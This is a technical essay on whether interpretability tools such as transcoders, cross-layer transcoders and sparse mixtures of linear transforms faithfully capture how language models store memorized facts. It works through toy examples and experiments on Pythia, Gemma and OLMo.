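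## If a transcoder shows a lookup table, does the model contain one?

When a transcoder has no latent for a stored fact, the fact ends up in the error term, so a researcher can see that something is missing. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A transcoder can devote a latent to a single input even though the model handles that input by a general rule. The transcoder's output is then accurate, but its latents show a table that the model doesn't contain.

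Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement computes its output in the same way as the original. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same sorted list. Olah points out that SAEs carried less risk of being unfaithful in this sense, because they describe a model's activations and not its computations. For transcoders the risk is limited, since a per-layer transcoder must match the model again after every layer, using only one nonlinear step each time. But a toy example shows that even within one step, a transcoder can compute its output differently from the model.

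### A memorized point in the absolute-value function

The layer in Olah's example replaces every number in its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is 0.7, the first neuron outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0. If xᵢ is −0.7, the two outputs are swapped. Most numbers in the training inputs are 0, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly this two-neuron solution.

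Olah then made one input common:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …)

When 5% of the training inputs were p, the transcoder developed a latent that contributes

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ and b are constants. This latent, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, detects p and writes p. The latents for the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer fire on p. Nothing in the original layer treats p differently from any other input.

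A simplified version without negative inputs shows what the transcoder gains and loses. Let λ = 1 and b = 2, and suppose that each of the three ordinary latents now reads its own number minus the other two:

| First three inputs | Ordinary latents write | Latent for p writes | Total | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
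| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The transcoder now needs one active latent for p instead of three, but it gets the last row completely wrong. If each number is nonzero in 2% of ordinary inputs, exactly two of the three are nonzero in about 0.12% of them, so this mistake barely affects the average error.

A datapoint feature of this kind appears only if the transcoder's training data repeats an input and its training rewards sparsity. When Olah varied both, the amount of memorization depended on their product. Famous names and standard texts are repeated in training data, and nearly all transcoders are trained to be sparse. But repetition also makes the language model itself more likely to memorize. A latent for Michael Jordan could therefore reflect a fact the model stores or just the transcoder's own training, and we can't tell which from how often his name appears.

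### Matching how the outputs change

The absolute-value layer and the simplified transcoder respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first number in p rises from 1 to 1.1, the absolute-value layer raises only its first output, by 0.1. The transcoder raises all three outputs by 0.1, because the change makes the latent for p more active and that latent writes to all three.

A matrix called the Jacobian records these responses for every pair of input and output. Olah proposes adding a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the two Jacobians:

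‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries for the transcoder and the layer. At p, the first three inputs and outputs give nine entries. The transcoder has a 1 in all nine, while the layer has a 1 in three and a 0 in the other six, so the penalty is 6.

Computing the full penalty for a language model would be very expensive. With Pythia's 2,560 dimensions, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries, and every token has its own. The method therefore picks random directions v and penalizes

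‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

Here J v is the change in output when the input moves slightly in direction v. Standard training software can calculate it with little compute. Averaged over many directions, the penalty on J v equals the full penalty up to a constant factor.

In the toy example, Jacobian matching removed the latent for p, although the latents for its three numbers remained slightly distorted. Jacobian matching should keep a latent for an entry that the model actually stores. If an MLP layer has an AND neuron for Michael Jordan, changing either half of the name changes the neuron's entire output, and a latent that copies the neuron responds the same way.

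The comparison is less clear when facts share neurons, as they do in the efficient storage schemes described earlier. Olah expects superposition to blur a model's Jacobian. If a feature uses ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian should have one large component for the active feature and about nine small ones for the others. A transcoder that matched the small components would be reproducing interference, so some mismatch is desirable, though it is unclear how much. A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty on Jacobian mismatch artificially, by using latents with large weights but very negative constants. These latents strongly affect the Jacobian but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

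### Addition as a list of sums

A short rule generates every sum, yet transcoders represent part of addition as a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Some transcoder latents respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and they promote answers ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the size of the sum, and together the two paths produce 95.

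Experiments on the model partly support this account. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the "6 + 9" latents spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

Latents for pairs of digits appear for the same reason as in the four-name problem. Both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 equal 5, but a latent that reads the two digits linearly and fires on both pairs must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A transcoder therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step and needs narrower latents first. The model's neurons have the same limitation, so the model also needs an intermediate step, but that step need not be a list of digit pairs.

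Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, give the example of a latent for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. They consider a lookup table of such latents accurate in some sense, but say that it misses key structure in the model and is very inefficient. The structure they mean is geometric. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that language models represent numbers partly by their position in repeating cycles, with lengths that include 2, 5, 10 and 100. For a cycle of 10, we can picture the digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart, with 6 at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Adding angles works for all 100 pairs of final digits, while a table needs a separate entry for each pair.

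Individual neurons in another model are consistent with this. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified a small group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that respond to numbers in such cycles and write answers with the same period. The group makes up 0.2% of the layer's neurons, but disabling all the others in that layer lowered accuracy on addition only from 95% to 86%.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* then looked for the same structure in three transcoders for that layer. Most of the latents that write to the same part of the residual stream closely matched individual neurons from the group, including their repeating patterns. Removing the contributions of 87 such latents reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Of the 87, 24 matched the neurons less well, and removing only those had no noticeable effect. The researchers regard these 24 as artifacts of incomplete training.

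A transcoder can evidently show the cycles instead of a table. But the researchers selected latents by where they write, so the search could have missed table latents that write elsewhere. The evidence for cycles comes from models other than Haiku, and in Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found important latents that don't fit a repeating pattern, such as one for numbers beginning with 95.

Olah distinguishes between failing to capture a mechanism and capturing it in too many pieces. The "6 + 9" latents could be an example of the second. They help predict the effects of interventions on the model, but a reader who saw only these latents wouldn't guess that a rule might connect them.

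### Replacing latents with linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues want units that can express such rules. Their alternative to a transcoder is a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT:

f(x) = sum over t of φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) × (UₜVₜ x)

The first factor, where φ is an activation function, determines whether unit t is active and how strongly. The second applies a matrix UₜVₜ to the input. A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, but the direction a MOLT unit writes in depends on the input, so one unit could in principle handle many related cases. The matrices have limited rank, between 32 and 512 in the group's best runs, which keeps the number of parameters manageable.

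On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, for the same number of active units. The comparison somewhat favors MOLTs because their units are much bigger. In a model with Pythia's dimensions, a transform of rank 512 has about 2.6 million parameters, while a transcoder latent has 5,120. Lindsey and colleagues matched total parameters but not the number in use at any one time.

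MOLTs also matched the Jacobians of MLP layers better than transcoders did in a test on the 18-layer model that the company's researchers had used for circuit tracing. The match got worse as transcoders grew but was more stable as MOLTs grew. Some of this advantage follows from the formula, because each active latent contributes only one independent direction to a transcoder's Jacobian, while an active MOLT unit can contribute hundreds. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) tests a closely related design on four models with up to 3 billion parameters and reports that it preserves their performance better than transcoders do.

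For a table with no structure, a MOLT might save space without making the table easier to understand. One unit could be active whenever the first name is Michael, with a matrix that turns "Jordan" into "basketball" and leaves "Duncan" without a sport. A second unit could do the reverse for Tim. This solves the four-name problem with one unit per first name instead of one per person, much like the gated layer described earlier. The first unit would be labeled "first name is Michael", but the matrix would contain everything that distinguishes one Michael from another. Lindsey and colleagues already find it harder to interpret what their transforms do than when they activate. They hope transforms will explain rare concepts as combinations of common parts, but unrelated facts don't have common parts.

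### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can depart further from the model's method than a per-layer transcoder (PLT) can, because a CLT's early latents can write directly to much later layers and bypass what the model computes in between.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrate this with a network whose weights they set by hand. The study appears in the listings of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The network has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

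(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f equals 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It outputs 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The computation has two steps, because i takes only the first layer's output as input.

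Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly using only eight latents in the first layer, and no latent in the second layer was ever active. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false. The CLT had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. A PLT trained on the same network kept both steps, with latents in the second layer that read e, f, g and h.

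The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. A latent counts as active once, however many layers it writes to, so in a CLT that keeps a fixed number of active latents, extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit. Other CLTs penalize each latent in proportion to the combined length of its decoder vectors, so an extra vector adds less to the penalty than a separate latent would. One latent with two decoder vectors of length 1, for different layers, has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two latents with one such vector each have a total of 2. With nine layers, the totals are 3 and 9.

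Online commenters questioned how much the toy example proves. One wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the original network give different answers, arguing that an unfaithful mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. It is easy to construct such inputs for a simplified one-step version. Take four latents of the form

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one latent for each combination of signs, and add up their outputs. On all 16 training inputs, the total equals i. Now let a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = 1 and d = 1. In the original network e is 2 and the other three neurons are 0, so i is 1. The one-step version outputs 0, because the largest of its four readings is 3 + 0 − 3.

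Another commenter asked whether the circuit matters if a one-step CLT reproduces the network everywhere. Lange replied that a CLT is supposed to reveal how the model solved the task, and that two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. Both positions seem reasonable for different purposes. Matching the model's outputs is enough to predict its behavior, but finding out whether it looked up an answer or worked it out also requires knowing the steps.

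The incentive also seems to affect CLTs for real language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while PLTs trained under matching conditions showed no such imbalance. *Cross-Layer TopK* finds a milder version in Qwen3-8B, where the number of active latents depends on both a layer's depth and how hard it is to reconstruct. The number peaks at about 14 in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. The early layers get more latents than their low error would suggest, including 13.8 at layer 3, and the last layer gets only 0.9.

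Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the decoder vectors separately, which would raise the penalty for writing to nine layers from 3 to 9. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were distributed.

### Two accounts of a memorized license

The MIT license accompanies a lot of software, so it appears many times in a language model's training data. Gemma-2-2B has memorized it, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues drew attribution graphs for this prediction using public PLTs and a public CLT, and got two quite different explanations.

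In the PLT graph, two groups of latents combine just before the answer. One promotes all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in the same tense. The "sell" group receives input from latents for software licenses and for the phrase "and/or", and also directly from words in the license. This direct input may be the memorized part. On this account, the model applies its general knowledge of grammar and adds a correction for the specific text.

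The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb latents. Its "sell" latents connect mostly to latents in the first two layers that identify individual tokens or fire on almost everything. It looks as though the model goes straight from the words of the license to the memorized answer.

To test the verb latents, the researchers generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents fired as expected on 11 of the first set and none of the second. Suppressing them on the license changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. The latents therefore represent something general that can influence the answer.

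This makes the PLT account more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Pushing against the present tense near the end of the model could turn "sell" into "selling" even if "sell" came from a pure lookup. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the PLTs. One commenter thought the example might show only that this particular CLT had missed a feature. The public PLTs and CLT also came from different groups, so some of the disagreement could reflect differences in training. The small networks described earlier favor the PLT account, because they also kept their general method and added exceptions to it when they memorized wrong sums.

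### Telling a real table from an invented one

Low reconstruction error does not settle such cases, even when the transcoder has the right number of latents. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and at most eight active on any token. Because so few neurons are active, most are readable, and the correct decomposition of each layer is known in advance. They then trained a transcoder on one layer with the same number of latents and the same limit on active latents. Its error fell to 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest decoder direction was only 0.709.

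Small perturbations are a more direct test because they show what the output depends on. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the layer 22 MLP in Gemma 3 4B and a public transcoder. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents that closely matched a single neuron, and the other latents together reached only about 0.05. When the researchers trained their own transcoders for this layer twice from different random starting weights, most latents without a close single-neuron match didn't reappear in the second run, although one type of transcoder had tens of thousands that did.

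These results are a reason to be cautious about any latent that matches no neuron and appears in only one training run, though such a latent could still be accurate. For example, a latent for Michael Jordan might summarize an entry that the model spreads over hundreds of neurons, so it would match no single neuron.

Larger perturbations can test a whole chain of latents, but comparing their effects in the model and its replacement is most reliable close to the perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to a model and to the corrected replacement they use for attribution graphs. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew from layer to layer after that.

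For a CLT latent that writes to several layers, researchers can cut the connection between those layers in the original model. If the later layer still makes its usual contribution, the layers work in parallel, and a single latent describes them accurately. If the contribution disappears, the later layer depends on an intermediate result that the latent leaves out. In the hand-built XOR network, cutting the connection destroys the answer. Google DeepMind's cuts between Pythia's lookup layers also impaired recall, so a CLT with a single Michael Jordan latent in layer 2 that writes "basketball" to all the later layers might hide a real dependence between them. But as in that experiment, a cut can also do harm for unrelated reasons.

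For individual latents, the test with swapped names such as "Michael Duncan" is useful here too. If the transcoder's output differed from the MLP layer's, that would show that they work differently. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that they work the same way, because different methods can produce the same output for any particular name.

Editing the model is another possible test, since Friedman and Song's edits appeared in the error term even when a prompt reworded the fact. But an edit writes a new entry regardless of how the model stored the original fact, so this test doesn't show whether the original was part of a table.

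Withholding examples from the transcoder during training might distinguish tables from rules more clearly. Suppose researchers train a transcoder on addition problems but leave out every problem whose final digits are 6 and 9. If the transcoder still predicts the MLP layer's output on 36 + 59, the layer's response to that pair must follow from its responses to other pairs, so the layer isn't using a separate entry. If the prediction fails, the layer might have a separate entry for the pair, or it might follow a rule that the transcoder didn't learn.

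The same experiment could work for athletes, using a transcoder trained without Tim Duncan's name. If his sport is a separate entry in the layer's table, training on other players should not help the transcoder predict what the layer writes for him. If it predicts "basketball" anyway, the layer is probably amplifying a signal from earlier layers. Repeating the test at each of Pythia's five lookup layers could show which ones look up the sport and which amplify it, provided that the transcoder succeeds on equally rare names that it did see in training.

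## Can the lookup be left as a black box, or handled by other methods?

After failing to explain how Pythia's early MLP layers look up an athlete's sport, Google DeepMind's team proposed leaving the step unexplained. Researchers study what the vectors in a model's embedding table represent and how later layers use them, but rarely ask how the table came to contain those vectors. The team suggested treating the early MLP layers the same way, as a table of multi-token embeddings. Researchers would start from attributes such as "plays basketball", which they can look for with a probe or an SAE at the last token of a name, and then trace the circuits that use those attributes.

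Someone using transcoders would then start the attribution graph after the lookup. The first nodes at "Jordan" would be the attributes present at that point, and no transcoder would have to approximate the layers that produced them.

### What a black box hides

Many practical questions concern what a model does with a fact. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper by other people, the latents for known names helped explain why it answered at all. Knowing how it stores who wrote which papers would have added little. Google DeepMind's team expects most of the computation relevant to such questions to happen in middle and later layers. They also think leaving the lookup as a black box loses little in Pythia's case. Text before the name barely affects the sport lookup, so adding facts about the name seems to be the only thing the early layers could be doing there.

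The team agrees that it is useless to describe an entire language model as a lookup table from texts to next words, although the description is technically correct. They consider the early layers different because far fewer inputs are relevant there. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, but only a small fraction of them are names that the model knows.

However, nobody has a list of those names. Anyone can print a model's whole embedding table, but the early MLP layers give some output for every sequence, whether or not it names anyone. The team concedes that without understanding the mechanism, it might be hard to check that researchers have found all the facts these layers add. Their partial answer is to measure how much of the model's performance the known facts account for. Suppose the average loss is 3.0, rises to 4.0 when a researcher removes the layers'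 output at names, and falls to 3.1 when the researcher writes in only the facts on a list. The list then recovers 90% of the lost performance.

Common names dominate this average, as they do a transcoder's average error, so a list could score well and still omit most of the rare facts. These omissions matter a great deal for finding out whether a model has memorized one particular thing, such as a leaked password, though they matter little for explaining typical behavior.

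An organizer of the challenge to write fact-storing weights by hand gives another reason to keep studying the mechanism. If memorized facts take up much of a model's weights, knowing what they look like would make the rest less confusing. A layer might be half facts and half general structure, and a researcher who treats the whole layer as a black box can't separate the two.

Google DeepMind's team considers its failure meaningful evidence against being able to fully reverse-engineer a model, and says that failing at any one task should lower expectations for others. The team doesn't think the failure makes interpretability much less relevant to AI alignment, because researchers can still study the important parts of a model closely and treat other parts as black boxes. They invite others to look for practical tasks that can't be done without understanding the lookup.

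### Replacing the whole table

If the lookup is a separate module, someone should be able to replace it with another. Dugan and colleagues did this in one-layer transformers that used fact-storing MLP layers to complete made-up sentences about authors and books. They replaced the MLP layer with one that stored entirely different facts. Without further training, the transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on words unrelated to the facts rose by less than about 3%.

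The same procedure can edit individual facts. Instead of adjusting the existing weights, as ROME and MEMIT do, Dugan and colleagues prepare a new MLP layer that holds the corrected table and swap it in. They score an edit by the geometric mean of three accuracies: on the edited facts, on the facts that should stay the same, and on reworded prompts. One bad result lowers this score a lot. Accuracies of 100%, 3% and 90% give

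(1.00 × 0.03 × 0.90)^(1/3) = 0.30

When an edit covered 10% of the facts, swapping scored about twice as high as the best-known methods for adjusting weights. In later experiments by Garcia and colleagues, swapping scored nearly perfectly, while earlier methods fell as low as about 30%.

Swapping also removes the old table, whereas an ordinary edit may leave the old fact in place and override it with a stronger one, possibly in another layer. This problem came up in the online discussion of the *Fact Finding* posts. But whoever builds the new table has to know every fact worth keeping, which is hard to find out when the lookup is a black box. Pythia spreads its sport lookup over five layers that also store many other facts, so a replacement that held only athletes' sports would erase the rest.

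Swapping the table can show what a model would do if the table had different entries, but not how the original layer stored the fact. The results partly support the black-box proposal, because the rest of the transformer worked with a table it wasn't trained with. But these were small networks whose MLP layer only stored facts.

### Does reasoning depend on memorized weights?

Lawrence Chan, who doubted that SAEs could explain memorized canary strings, suggested that a black box might be enough for safety because perhaps no "interesting" cognition depends heavily on memorization that people can't interpret. If so, researchers might still recognize the circuits that build on the facts behind a dangerous capability without learning how the model stores those facts, or even what all of them are. This resembles an older hope about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Its neural networks are opaque,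 but its performance owes much to a search procedure that people understand.

One way to test this is to damage the weights that memorization relies on and see what a model can still do. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, find such weights by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, curvature is high in some directions, because a small change to the right weights ruins the recall. Averaged over many passages, however, curvature in those directions is lower than in directions that all the passages use. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and 0 for 999 others averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 averages 1. Low average curvature therefore points to weights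 that few inputs need.

Computing the curvature of every combination of weights would be impossible in a large model, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, the procedure is:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. Record the vectors a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the loss responds to changes there.
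2. Average the products a aᵀ into a matrix A and the products g gᵀ into a matrix G. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A and uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues μⱼ and λᵢ.
3. Rewrite W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀW vⱼ. The curvature of each component is approximately λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they hold a chosen share of the total, and delete the others.

They edited three MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and kept 60% of the curvature. After the edit, the model could continue only 3.4% of a set of memorized training passages word for word, down from 99.9%. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune the method, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8 (lower is better).

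Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Facts evidently depend on narrowly used weights more than logic does, but much less than recitation does. The damage also varied by type of fact. Accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on a country's largest city changed by only a few points. Merullo and colleagues link this to how often each type of fact appears in training text, though they ranked the types by an indirect measure taken from an earlier OLMo model.

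The results for logical reasoning are encouraging for Chan's hope, but a word problem about sheep shows where it could fail. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same plan as the original and correctly got 20, 80 and 160, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. A dangerous capability could likewise combine a readable plan with a specific piece of stored information that determines whether the plan works. Someone who understood only the circuits might recognize the plan but be unable to judge how likely it was to succeed.

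The experiment tests the hope only indirectly, because weights that few inputs need may still be readable. Merullo and colleagues point out that the deleted components could contain precise structure for arithmetic instead of memorized answers. The edit's effect on factual recall is also unclear. They edited layers 23 to 25 of OLMo, which has 32 layers, but Pythia, which also has 32, retrieves an athlete's sport by about layer 6. If OLMo works similarly, the edit left the lookup intact and damaged something that uses its results.

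A second experiment shows more clearly what remains when a memorized answer is removed. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. The classifier gave the memorized label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. After they deleted low-curvature components, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Like the small transformers that learned wrong sums, the classifier had apparently kept a general method that the memorized exceptions overrode. No general method could produce Michael Jordan's sport from his name, so removing that kind of stored fact would leave at most a guess.

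Curvature can therefore help show whether recall depends on weights that few other inputs use. It doesn't identify the weights for one athlete or explain how the components it produces turn a name into a sport.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to find the particular weights that a model needs for each input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

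W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction v and writes one direction u, much as a transcoder latent does, but it belongs to the model's own weights. A second network predicts which parts matter on each token. During training, an adversary weakens or deletes the other parts in whatever combination changes the model's output most, and the method penalizes that change.

The adversary is meant to rule out an invented lookup table. Suppose someone made up a separate set of weights for each training example, each giving the right output when used alone, and claimed that only that set matters for that example. This decomposition would reproduce the training data perfectly without describing anything in the model. It fails when the adversary can leave any combination of the unused sets in place, because the weights made up for Tim Duncan would disturb the answer for Michael Jordan.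 Standard transcoder training has no comparable safeguard against memorizing an input that the model handles by a general rule.

However, a strict adversary can also reject a table that the model really contains. Suppose the matrix memory described earlier, which adds up one term per fact, stores 1,000 baseball players whose name vectors each overlap with Michael Jordan's by about 0.02, with random sign. These overlaps mostly cancel, so the score for "baseball" is only around 0.6 in size, while Jordan's own entry gives "basketball" a score of 1. If the adversary deletes only the players with negative overlaps, the score for "baseball" rises to about 8 and the answer becomes wrong, even though every part was a genuine entry in the table.

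Bushnaq and colleagues discuss this kind of interference but don't know how much robustness to require. Their decomposition holds up moderately well when an adversarial search for a damaging combination runs for 20 steps, but doesn't hold up at all when the search runs for 160.

The decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which 205 matter on an average token. In an experiment that resembles changing an entry in a table, Bushnaq and colleagues found a part in an MLP layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They left the direction it reads unchanged and made it write the letter "o", so that the model predicted surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The researchers chose this case because the model had only a few parts for emoticons.

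Nobody seems to have tried the method on facts about people. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes the method's predecessor, mentions memorization mechanisms as a subject for future research, and the main case studies by Bushnaq and colleagues concern pronouns and closing brackets. If the method worked on facts, it could show which weights the model needs for Michael Jordan's sport and whether it also needs them for his team or for other athletes, which would be closer to an explanation than anything curvature provides.

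It would still leave out an essential step, which is how the two names combine. The four-name problem shows that linear parts can't combine them, so this can only happen at the neurons' nonlinear function. Bushnaq and colleagues say their graphs track how strongly parts influence one another but not how they interact at that function, which they have only begun to study.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

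In the fourth *Fact Finding* post, Google DeepMind's team suggests asking why a network gives an answer instead of how it computes one. Influence functions do this by estimating how the answer would change if one training example had counted slightly more. For a training example z and an answer score s,

influence of z on s = −(∇s)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, H is the curvature matrix of the training loss, and ∇s is the gradient of the answer's score. The last two factors estimate how the weights would move if z counted more in training, allowing for the effect on the other examples' loss. The first factor converts that movement into a change in the answer's score.

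Suppose that a model has a single adjustable number θ, its score for "Michael Jordan plays basketball". Nine training passages support the statement (y = 1), and one is about his season in minor-league baseball (y = 0). With a loss of ½(θ − y)² per passage, training sets θ to the average, 0.9. H is 10, so the influence of each passage is

(y − 0.9) ÷ 10

This gives +0.01 for each basketball passage and −0.09 for the baseball one, so the formula predicts that removing the baseball passage would raise θ by 0.09. Retraining without it would actually raise θ by 0.10, to 1.0. In a real model the estimate is much rougher, because H is far too large to compute exactly and training doesn't end at a perfect minimum.

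Influence functions would be uninteresting for a network trained only on a list of facts, as Google DeepMind's team acknowledges, because we already know which entry each answer came from. A language model picks up facts while learning to predict all kinds of text, so the sources of its answers are less obvious. Influence functions could help distinguish a stored fact from a rule of thumb. If the passages that most influence the model's answer about an athlete's sport all mention that athlete, the model has probably memorized that fact. If many of them are about other people with similar names, it may be using a rule of thumb based on names. The team doesn't report trying this on the athletes it studied.

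*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows 128 sequences through Pythia's saved checkpoints. It tests whether memorization can be predicted from measures such as how closely a sequence's effect on the weights aligns with the original training update.

Methods of this kind can identify the training text a fact came from, which would help in correcting or removing it there. They can't show how the network looks the fact up, because networks trained on the same data can store it differently, as Attri and Guth's image classifiers seem to have done.
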